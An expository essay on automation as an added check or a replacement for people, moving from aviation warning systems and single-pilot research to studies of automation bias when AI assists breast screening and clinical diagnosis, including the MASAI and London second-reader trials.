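Aviation has used automation both to add a check and to take over work. From the mid-1970s, regulators required airliners to carry ground-proximity warning systems, which alert the crew if the aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. Both pilots still do all their usual work. The system measures height with radio waves, so it can warn correctly even when the crew has misread a map or set the ordinary altimeter wrongly. Crashes in which pilots flew a working airliner into the ground became much rarer, although better training and air traffic control also contributed.

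Collision warnings work on a similar principle. Two aircraft exchange signals directly, and if they get too close, one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend, without relying on controllers. An added check still needs a rule for disagreements. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, a Russian crew received a warning to climb while the controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller and hit a cargo aircraft that was descending in response to its own warning. All 71 people aboard died. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled a visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. International rules now make clear that pilots must follow the collision warning.

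Autopilots, by contrast, took over much of the flying. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how this can affect the people who remain. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the parts that they can't automate, which are often the hardest, such as taking over when the machine fails. Operators lose the daily practice that would help them with these parts, and people are poor at watching for hours for something that rarely happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a human, may require the most spending on training.

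Air France flight 447 fits this argument closely. It crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French accident investigators' 2012 report, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three sets, but the same ice affected them all. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the wings lost lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot identified the stall. The captain returned after about a minute and a half but did not resolve the confusion. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

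The investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at that altitude with unreliable speed readings. The accident is therefore better evidence that automation can leave people unprepared for rare cases than that these pilots had lost a skill. It also shows the limits of human redundancy, because the second pilot was watching the same confusing instruments.

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and varied the amount of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. If thinking skills fade faster than manual ones, Bainbridge's warning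 may apply more strongly to diagnosis than to flying.

Regulators responded mostly with advice. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more practice flying by hand. The FAA also adopted a binding rule that year on simulator training in stall recovery, which airlines had until 2019 to meet. But in 2016, the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand, so it could not know whether its advice was working.

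### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed going further and leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. This is the closest parallel in aviation to removing a second reader. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study of the idea commissioned by EASA, drew on earlier research, interviews, a survey of pilots and two sets of simulator experiments. In the experiments, one pilot was away from the cockpit for two and a half hours, including the time needed to wake up and catch up. European guidance currently allows rests of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

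Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet demonstrate that letting one pilot fly alone is as safe as flying with two. A computer could check some predictable tasks, but they found no technology or procedure that could fully replace one pilot's check on the other's decisions. In a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only when the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together.

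A colleague also notices when a pilot is unwell or falling asleep. In an older simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could detect it as reliably as a person. Flying alone for long periods is also tiring. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

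Waking the second pilot may not help straight away, since grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. Crews also struggled to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. When a passenger fell ill in the simulator, pilots who called their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited.

The proposal resembles forms of AI triage in which a second person sees only the cases that the first reader or the AI flags, because both rely on one person and a machine to detect when someone else is needed. But a reader who has overlooked a tumour has no reason to ask for help, unlike a pilot with an engine fire, who knows that something is wrong.

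The study does not show that flying with one pilot in the cruise is unsafe. It had few participants, and manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they planned to add. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not a pilot's rest had been interrupted, although by then the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit. But those who wanted to remove a pilot had the burden of proof, and they had not met it. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA needs more research and new technology before it can recommend single-pilot operation of large airliners.

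IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot make up for a missing pilot. Pilots and manufacturers both have a financial interest in the question, but IFALPA's distinction matches the evidence so far. Warning systems added to two-pilot cockpits have a strong safety record, and no one has yet found a full substitute for the second pilot.

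### Where medicine is different

Pilots and reactor operators usually learn of a serious failure within minutes or hours, but a radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for years, if ever. Because accidents are rare, nuclear plants test their safety equipment regularly, and a screening service can do something similar with old images whose outcome is known. A weakness of such tests, which Bunn noticed in mock attacks on nuclear sites, is that participants know they are being tested and may behave differently.

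Errors are also far more common in medicine, and each usually harms one patient rather than hundreds. A reactor's safety systems should fail at most once in every 1,000 times they are needed, whereas screening programmes miss at least 15% of cancers. It can therefore be reasonable to accept some new errors from AI if it prevents a larger number of existing ones. Medical errors are also frequent enough for researchers to count in trials, whereas meltdowns are too rare. The exception is rare shared failures, which are more like industrial accidents than a series of individual mistakes. For example, a faulty software update that hit dozens of screening centres at once could give thousands of women unreliable results within weeks.

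Engineers can often design equipment to fail safely, such as a reactor that shuts down when a sensor stops working. Screening has no equally safe default, because recalling every woman whose result is in doubt would cause needless anxiety and biopsies, and would fill the clinics that women with cancer need.

The same problem arises with staffing. An airline with only one pilot available can cancel the flight, which inconveniences passengers but doesn't hurt them, whereas if a screening service stopped whenever it lacked a second reader, cancers would grow in the meantime. Many hospitals have never had a second reader, and there AI could add a check alongside a single overstretched radiologist, much as ground-proximity warnings did for flight crews. A programme that already has two readers and plans to keep only one is closer to an airline that wants to let the second pilot sleep.

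## Do clinicians check less carefully when a machine is checking too?

In the worked example of 1,000 cancers, the benefit of the AI disappeared once the human reader found only 31% of the cancers the AI missed, instead of 58%. Psychologists have measured this kind of decline since the early 1990s, first in people monitoring simulated aircraft and later in doctors reading images and case notes. In most experiments, people made more mistakes when the machine was wrong. The size of the loss in ordinary practice is much less certain, because nearly all the experiments took place under artificial conditions.

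### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency, the lapse in monitoring described earlier, differs from automation bias, the habit of following the machine's advice. Suppose a mammogram shows a faint distortion that the AI has not marked. A complacent reader glances over the image and misses it. A reader with automation bias may notice it but decide it is harmless because the AI didn't mark it. Both readers wrongly clear the woman, so researchers who look only at the final decision can't tell whether complacency or bias caused the error. Automation bias can also lead a reader to recall a healthy woman because the AI marked something harmless.

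*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it changed every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were catching far fewer of its failures than the others. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

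They were evidently able to check, but stopped doing it well when other work competed for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, built a general explanation on this. People have limited attention, and they shift it away from a source that seldom shows a problem and towards tasks that need them. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this happens to experts as well as novices and that practice alone does not cure it. They also argued that automation bias depends partly on the same process, because people who accept advice without looking at the other evidence are withholding attention from it.

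If this account is right, people should check more reliable machines less carefully. *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) found that people monitored a system less well as it became more reliable and as they came to trust it more. In breast screening, if one woman in 120 has cancer, a reader who sees 5,000 mammograms a year will see about 42 cancers. An AI that misses 20% of them will wrongly clear about eight women, among thousands it clears correctly. A reader who searches every cleared image as carefully as before will almost always find nothing, and so would have little reason to stay suspicious.

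Some researchers dislike the word "complacency" for this reduced checking. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues repeat the objection that using it blames the operator when the problem often lies in the tool's design. Spending less effort checking a source that is nearly always right can be a sensible use of time, even though it leaves some patients worse off.

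The attention account applies less clearly to a radiologist in a quiet room with one image on the screen. Based on the 1993 experiment, we would expect little complacency there. But researchers have also found automation bias in people with a single task, possibly because some advice is hard to verify. For example, to check whether an AI has overlooked a tumour, a radiologist has to search the whole image again.

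### Cancers the computer did not mark

In the British trial of computer prompts mentioned earlier, 50 readers did no better or worse on average with the prompts than without. But the program missed too few cancers for the trial to show how readers behave when it fails. For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled a set of 60 cases on which the program had done badly. It had correctly marked only ten of the 30 cancers. On 11 it had marked harmless areas instead, and on nine it had marked nothing. Twenty readers who knew the program from the trial judged the cases with its output, without being told that it would perform much worse this time.

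Readers who saw the computer's prompts found only 52% of the cancers. To learn whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers showed the same images without the prompts to 19 other readers, who found 68%.

| What the program had done | Cancers found with prompts | Cancers found without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

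Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. When those six are excluded, readers found 33% of the unmarked cancers with prompts and 54% without.

Because the researchers planned the second study only after the first had surprised them, they could not assign readers to the groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The readers with prompts also found somewhat fewer of the correctly marked cancers and recalled somewhat fewer healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they suggest that this group may have been more reluctant to recall women in general. The gap between the groups was widest for unmarked cancers, as one would expect if the prompts were responsible, but a more reluctant group would also fall furthest behind on the faintest cancers.

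At least some of the readers did not notice how badly the program was doing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the usual proportion of cancers. Five found the prompts more useful than before, because fewer of them were distracting.

The program's false alarms may explain why a missing prompt influenced readers so strongly. In one evaluation it placed about two prompts on each case, and most screening cases are normal, so readers could learn to give little weight to a prompt and more to its absence. *Computer Aided Detection* describes three ways this might lead to a missed cancer. Readers may stop searching too soon, or may see something ambiguous and take the missing prompt as reassurance. They may also lean towards "no recall" from the start because they know the prompts will give them a second chance. They would then miss more cancers even while following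 the instructions, because they would never change a decision on account of a missing prompt.

Some direct evidence supports these explanations. In an observational study, one reader said of a borderline image that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", although the program's maker intended the marks only to draw attention, not to help with diagnosis. Alberdi's team later examined 5,839 written reports from the British trial, which recorded the exact spots that readers had found suspicious. Readers were less likely to detect an unmarked cancer, or to consider it malignant, when they used the program. Inattention and misplaced reassurance may therefore both have contributed.

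### Help for weaker readers, harm to stronger ones

An average can hide opposite effects on different people. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) looked for such effects in data from the same British trial. They measured each reader's unaided skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which gives 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. The readers scored from 0.37 to 0.76. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the proportion of readers who missed it without help. They then used a statistical model to estimate how the prompts changed the chance of a correct recall at each combination of skill and difficulty.

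Prompts raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, or about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980. They lowered the sensitivity of the six most skilled readers by 14.5 points on the 15 harder cancers, or about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 90.

The estimated loss is based on very few readers, and its margin of error runs from 3 to 26 points. Povyakalo and colleagues also separated strong readers from weak ones, and easy cancers from hard ones, after looking at the data. People who score best in one session tend to do slightly worse in another by chance alone, which could make the prompts look harmful. The researchers thought this mattered little, because readers with higher skill scores were not clearly better at finding cancers. Only a new trial could settle the question.

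The pattern is still plausible. The program was good at detecting easy cancers, which weaker readers sometimes overlook, and bad at detecting hard ones, which mainly strong readers find. Researchers have seen a similar effect with spelling and grammar checkers, where errors the software missed damaged skilled writers' work more than that of less skilled writers. If the same is true of mammography, prompts do the most harm to the performance of the readers a screening programme relies on for its hardest cases, such as the two specialists in the Dutch study of reader pairs.

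### When the machine gives a verdict

The program in the British trial only marked spots. Newer systems also give a score or a suggested category, which a tired reader can adopt without further thought.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 80% and 20% for inexperienced ones.

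According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with unaided reading, so these falls do not measure how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. Correct suggestions probably raised the first figure in each pair and wrong ones probably lowered the second, so unaided accuracy probably lies between the two. A radiologist can also choose the wrong category and still make the right decision about recall. But the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, and that experience gives some protection.

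One eye-tracking experiment did include unaided reading, with ten NHS readers judging 60 mammography examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cases less often and for shorter periods. This suggests that they were paying less attention, not only changing their minds about something they had already seen. The 32-point fall in sensitivity is slightly larger than the 27-point fall that cancelled the AI's benefit in the worked example.

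Lower sensitivity is not always a sign of careless reading. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a Swedish experiment in which three breast radiologists double-read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. With AI, sensitivity after the consensus discussion fell from 81% to 75%, and the average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13. The radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found 16 they had missed without it. However, specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

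After seeing the AI's output, the first readers withdrew 66 suspicions and the second reader withdrew 102, while together they added only six. Most of the withdrawals were correct, but 57 were for women who had cancer. Readers were more likely to withdraw a suspicion wrongly when the sign was subtle, such as a distortion, than when they had seen the bright specks of calcium that can indicate cancer.

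At the same rates among 12,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, radiologists using AI would detect six fewer cancers and recall over 2,000 fewer healthy women. Radiologists in ordinary screening don't recall a third of healthy women, so programmes wouldn't face this trade-off in practice, though many would accept it. Radiologists recalled that many in this study because half of the women had cancer. The AI's threshold matched the average radiologist's specificity in normal screening, and using it brought them back towards their usual caution about recalls. The shorter reading time with AI in this study could reflect less searching, fewer doubtful cases to think over, or greater familiarity, since the AI session always came second.

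### What artificial conditions do to the figures

Test sets contain far more cancer than real screening does, and readers adjust to this. The doctors who first read the Swedish mammograms in routine screening found 61% of the cancers, with a specificity of 98%. The radiologists in the experiment found 81% without AI. When an AI distracts unusually alert readers, their detection rate can fall further, so the drop in the experiment may exaggerate the loss in routine work.

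Planted errors inflate the overall harm, because 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is many times the rate a hospital would tolerate. But readers who notice frequent mistakes may become wary and catch a larger share of them than they would of a trusted tool's rare mistakes. An experimenter can limit this wariness by starting with a run of correct answers, as Dratsch and colleagues did.

Simulated AI is also a problem because researchers decide where it goes wrong. Real systems tend to fail on difficult cases, many of which the reader would have missed anyway. In the British trial, unaided readers found only 43% of the cancers that the program got wrong, compared with 71% in the eye-tracking experiment, so the program's errors could cause readers to miss a smaller share of these cancers. Participants may also try less hard than usual because no patient suffers if they make a mistake in a test, or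 harder because they know that someone is watching.

The effect on patients depends on how often the AI errs as well as how people respond to it. If an AI misses 200 of 1,000 cancers and the reader's detection rate on those drops from 71% to 39%, the reader misses 64 cancers they would have found alone. To make up for this, the AI would have to raise the reader's detection rate on the other 800 by eight percentage points. If the AI missed only 100 cancers, the same drop would lead the reader to miss 32 more, and a gain of less than four points on the other 900 would make up for it. Patients can therefore benefit from a more accurate AI even if it makes readers no more careful. A much larger fall in vigilance could cancel that benefit, and the experiments can't rule this out because few of them used a tool that was nearly always right.

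### Advice from language models

A language model gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, often with reasons and references. Checking that diagnosis can take about as much thought as working it out from scratch.

Doctors trained to use AI can still reason less accurately when its advice contains errors. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group could consult a model's unaltered suggestions on six written cases. The other group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six, and this group reasoned less accurately. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect. The comparison group also had unaltered advice to help them, so part of the gap could come from the other group losing that help rather than being misled.

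The two are easier to separate if doctors answer before they see the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw an answer from a language model that cites medical sources, judged whether the citations supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

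In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%), so they did not follow the model blindly. The citations seemed to make a large difference. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the citations supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

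These numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in a source, and some questions may have been harder than others. Relying on citations was also reasonable, because the model was right on 93% of the questions where most of the raters saw support for its answer and on 66% of the others. The danger is that a doctor who opens the source and finds something that seems to fit may feel they have checked the answer independently, even though the model chose the evidence.

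### What a rate of 7% means

Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample partly to decide whether it contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. For *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to make this estimate for 20 images, then again two weeks later with an AI's prediction. The researchers had trained a working AI system for the study, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

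The AI tool brought the average estimate closer to the truth, but it caused slightly more errors than it corrected at a 25% threshold, which can determine whether a laboratory runs a test on a suitable sample. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (7%), a participant who had correctly placed a sample above or below the threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. Only 29 estimates moved from the wrong side to the right side in response to a correct prediction.

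The 7% is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong predictions must be higher. But people also change their estimates from one fortnight to the next without any advice, so some of the 38 may have crossed the threshold by chance. A third round without AI would have shown how many.

Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier review that put the rate of such harmful reversals at 6% to 11% in several medical fields. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong computer advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 7%. The 26% is the increase in errors when the advice is wrong, while the 7% depends on how often the AI is wrong.

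Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. Each half had 19 harmful reversals, but the mistaken estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Participants gave the AI's prediction more weight when they were short of time, and less weight if they were more experienced. A department that introduces AI to get through more cases might therefore create the conditions in which staff rely on it most.

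### Readers who distrust the machine

Clinicians can also be more critical of a machine than of a colleague. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and saw the first reader's marks as plain boxes on the image. The researchers randomized whether those marks came from an AI or from one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader knew which.

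With the correctness of the first opinion held constant, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when that opinion came from the AI. Most of the difference came from false alarms, which second readers overturned more readily when the AI had raised them. They also corrected more errors when they knew the source of the first opinion (19.1%) than when they didn't (13.6%). This is the opposite of the pattern expected from automation bias, and it suggests that hiding the AI's involvement could make readers less critical.

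Second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of a radiologist, but the final readings were still less accurate when the AI had read first. Sensitivity after the second reading was 85.2% when the AI had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. Specificity was 79.5% and 83.6% respectively. The AI had raised many more false alarms, and the second readers corrected only some of them. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, but none that a human colleague had marked.

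The readers had good reason to be wary, because 304 of the 420 spots that the AI marked were not cancer, and they had seen a summary of its accuracy and common mistakes beforehand. Under the attention account, people should keep checking a machine that is visibly unreliable. But Dratsch and colleagues had given their radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row, so the two experiments may differ mainly in how trustworthy the tool seemed. If so, some of the scepticism would fade as the AI improved. Sossavi's result also provides little evidence about cancers that an AI fails to mark, because these leave no box on the screen for the reader to question. The other mammography experiments found the largest losses with such cancers.

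Doctors can show a similar reluctance when they use language models. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but one explanation its researchers offered is that the physicians dismissed correct suggestions.

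Clinicians can defer too much to people as well as to machines. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. The Scottish second readers who tended to agree with more experienced colleagues may also have been deferring too much. A fair test of AI in double reading would therefore compare it with a second reader who has human failings, including a tendency to defer.

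### A vigilance test in live screening

Laboratory findings about attention do not always hold in a working clinic. Psychologists have long known that people in experiments detect fewer rare targets the longer they watch for them. If this were true of mammography, two readers who went through a batch in the same order would both be least likely to spot a cancer near the end, and might miss the same ones. Having the second reader go through the batch in reverse would then make shared misses less likely.

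Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*. The trial included almost 1.2 million women at 46 English screening centres. Each batch of mammograms was randomly assigned to be read by the second reader in the same order as the first or in reverse. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women when the order was reversed and in 0.87% when it was the same, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recall rates were also nearly identical. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, found that readers raised fewer false alarms as a session went on, with no significant change in sensitivity.

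None of these readers had AI, so the trial does not show that they would stay as careful if AI were also checking the images. Fatigue over a batch of images is also a different problem from trust in a tool that is usually right. But a well-established laboratory effect did not appear among experts doing their normal work, which is a reason not to assume that a screening programme would see the same falls in performance as small AI experiments. The trial also showed that a national service can randomise how its readers work without interrupting screening, so it could measure the effect of AI on their vigilance in the same way.

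## What happens when AI replaces one of two human readers?

The experiments on attention suggest that a reader may search less carefully when an AI is also checking, but they don't show whether screening patients would end up better or worse off. To find that out, researchers have to remove a reader and count the cancers. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) has done this with tens of thousands of women. Other studies have only simulated replacing a reader, either by using old mammograms or by working out what one reader and an AI would have decided while two people still read every image.

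### One reader for most women

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each woman's images a score from 1 to 10. Images that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. The radiologists also saw the program's marks on suspicious areas.

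| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds. For example, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 were larger than two centimetres or more advanced, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively because the numbers are small. Despite the AI group's better sensitivity, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Sánchez reviews. In the same analysis, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it.

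Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in readings. If all of that came from dropping second readings, about 88% of the women in the AI group had a single human reader. The other 12% had two readers and the AI, one check more than usual. MASAI therefore removed human redundancy for most women but kept it for those the AI rated most likely to have cancer.

### What the Swedish result establishes

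MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. The researchers set the margin in advance at 20% more interval cancers. AI-supported reading would pass if the whole range of true differences compatible with the results stayed within that margin. The range ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed.

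Among 100,000 women, about 176 would have an interval cancer after double reading. With AI support, the number could plausibly be from 114 to 208. The trial makes a large increase unlikely, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the 12% lower rate with AI may be due to chance.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. Radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other group, judging from the published figures. That is 76 more, yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with similar numbers of tumours. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round or later, and finding those early could save lives. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have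 caused harm, but detecting them still raises measured sensitivity.

MASAI also tested two changes together. The AI's score determined how many people read each case, and its marks helped those readers. Dropping the second reader may have caused some cancers to be missed, while the marks helped readers find more than enough to make up for them. The trial could not test this because no group had only one of the changes. A programme that used the scores to save staff time but hid the marks from its readers could not count on the same results.

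The trial also can't show whether readers searched less carefully. Its results already include the effect of any lost vigilance, so this did not leave the women in the AI group noticeably worse off. But a reader who relied on the AI's marks would offer less protection if the program failed, which MASAI was not designed to test.

### When arbitrators overrule the AI

In MASAI, the AI mostly decided who would get a second reader. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct replacement, keeping the first reader's original decision but replacing the second reader's with one from Google's AI. The study used mammograms that two London screening centres had taken years earlier, so the researchers knew which women were diagnosed with cancer within the following 39 months.

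Earlier studies of this kind had simulated arbitration, but Warren and colleagues had 22 experienced readers do it. The readers worked in pairs and arbitrated 8,732 cases, some with the original two human opinions and some with one human opinion and the AI's marks. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall. The study had 45,602 women left after exclusions, almost all of which were for images the AI couldn't process, such as those of women with breast implants.

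After arbitration, a reader and the AI had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two human readers. The sensitivities look low because they count every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that the original readers could not have seen. Warren and colleagues had set a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points, which would have allowed the AI arm to miss about a tenth of the cancers that two readers find. The result is compatible with a loss of at most 0.7 points.

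But there was a large change during arbitration that the overall figures don't show. The table shows the share of cancers that at least one of the two readers flagged and the share that the arbitrators then recalled.

| When the cancer was diagnosed | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
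| Before the next screening (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together flagged about a third of the 136 cancers that later appeared as interval cancers, twice as many as two human readers did. After arbitration, 12 were still flagged in the AI arm and eight in the human arm. Most of the AI's advantage disappeared because the arbitrators dismissed its findings.

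The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Warren and colleagues could check 84 of these against the known position of the cancer. In 36 cases, the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who saw nothing alarming there was right about the marked area, even though the woman had cancer. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer. In 20, it had also marked harmless areas, which may have made the real finding less convincing. The remaining four women each had more than one cancer, and the AI had correctly marked only one in each woman.

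Earlier mammograms may also have misled the arbitrators. They had older images to compare in 75% of the 93 cases, but in only about half of all the arbitrations involving the AI. The readers knew that the AI didn't look at older images. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, but some cancers grow slowly enough to look unchanged.

The cancers that the arbitrators wrongly dismissed don't show that they were too suspicious of the AI. They also overruled it 2,307 times when it had flagged a healthy woman, or about 25 times for each cancer they wrongly dismissed. Recalling every woman whose AI flag they overruled would have found at most one cancer for every 26 additional recalls, whereas one in five of the women recalled in the AI arm had cancer. The assessment clinic might also have missed tumours where the AI's mark was in the wrong place.

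Still, 24 cancers with a single correct mark are a real loss, and some of it may be avoidable. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. The readers' training was a short video and 100 example cases. At the end, most said they only "somewhat trusted" the tool. Second readers in Sossavi's experiment were also more sceptical of the AI than of a colleague. Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers what kind of abnormality the AI detected and with what confidence, and giving them feedback on which of its findings turned out to be cancer.

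Arbitrators' instructions may also matter. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which senior readers reviewed women whom only the AI had flagged and were told to recall them for subtle changes as well as clearly suspicious ones. Such a rule would catch some of the cancers missed in London, but it would also cause more false alarms.

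In this study, arbitration still limited unnecessary recalls, as it usually does. But when an AI replaces the second reader, the arbitrators also decide whether to act on its extra findings. They can dismiss a correct finding because they can't see it themselves, so the AI's accuracy on stored images will overstate what it adds to a programme that arbitrates in this way.

### What the second human reader was adding

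In a larger companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the same Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS services and calculated what would have happened if it had replaced the second reader. The study did not include live arbitration.

The results show unusually directly how much each kind of second check adds. Within 39 months, 2,001 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. The published rates imply that the first reader flagged about 875 of them and missed about 1,125. The second human reader flagged about 120 of those missed, and the AI flagged about 310.

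Both numbers are small compared with 1,125, partly because many of the tumours weren't yet visible. The human figure is also low because, at four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. A service that hid the first opinion might therefore lose more by giving up its second reader.

Kelly and colleagues also found that one reader with AI flagged 231 cancers that two human readers missed, but missed 40 that the two human readers flagged. Most of the cancers in both groups were of the more dangerous kinds, invasive or high-grade. The exchange looks favourable, but the 231 women who would benefit are different from the 40 whose cancers would be missed without the second human reader.

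These counts and the headline result, that the AI would raise detection by 18% to 20%, were measured before arbitration. In the London study, where people made the final decisions, the AI arm found only about nine more cancers than the human arm, an increase of less than 3%. The benefit in practice probably depends on how arbitrators learn to treat the AI's findings, and could lie anywhere between these two estimates.

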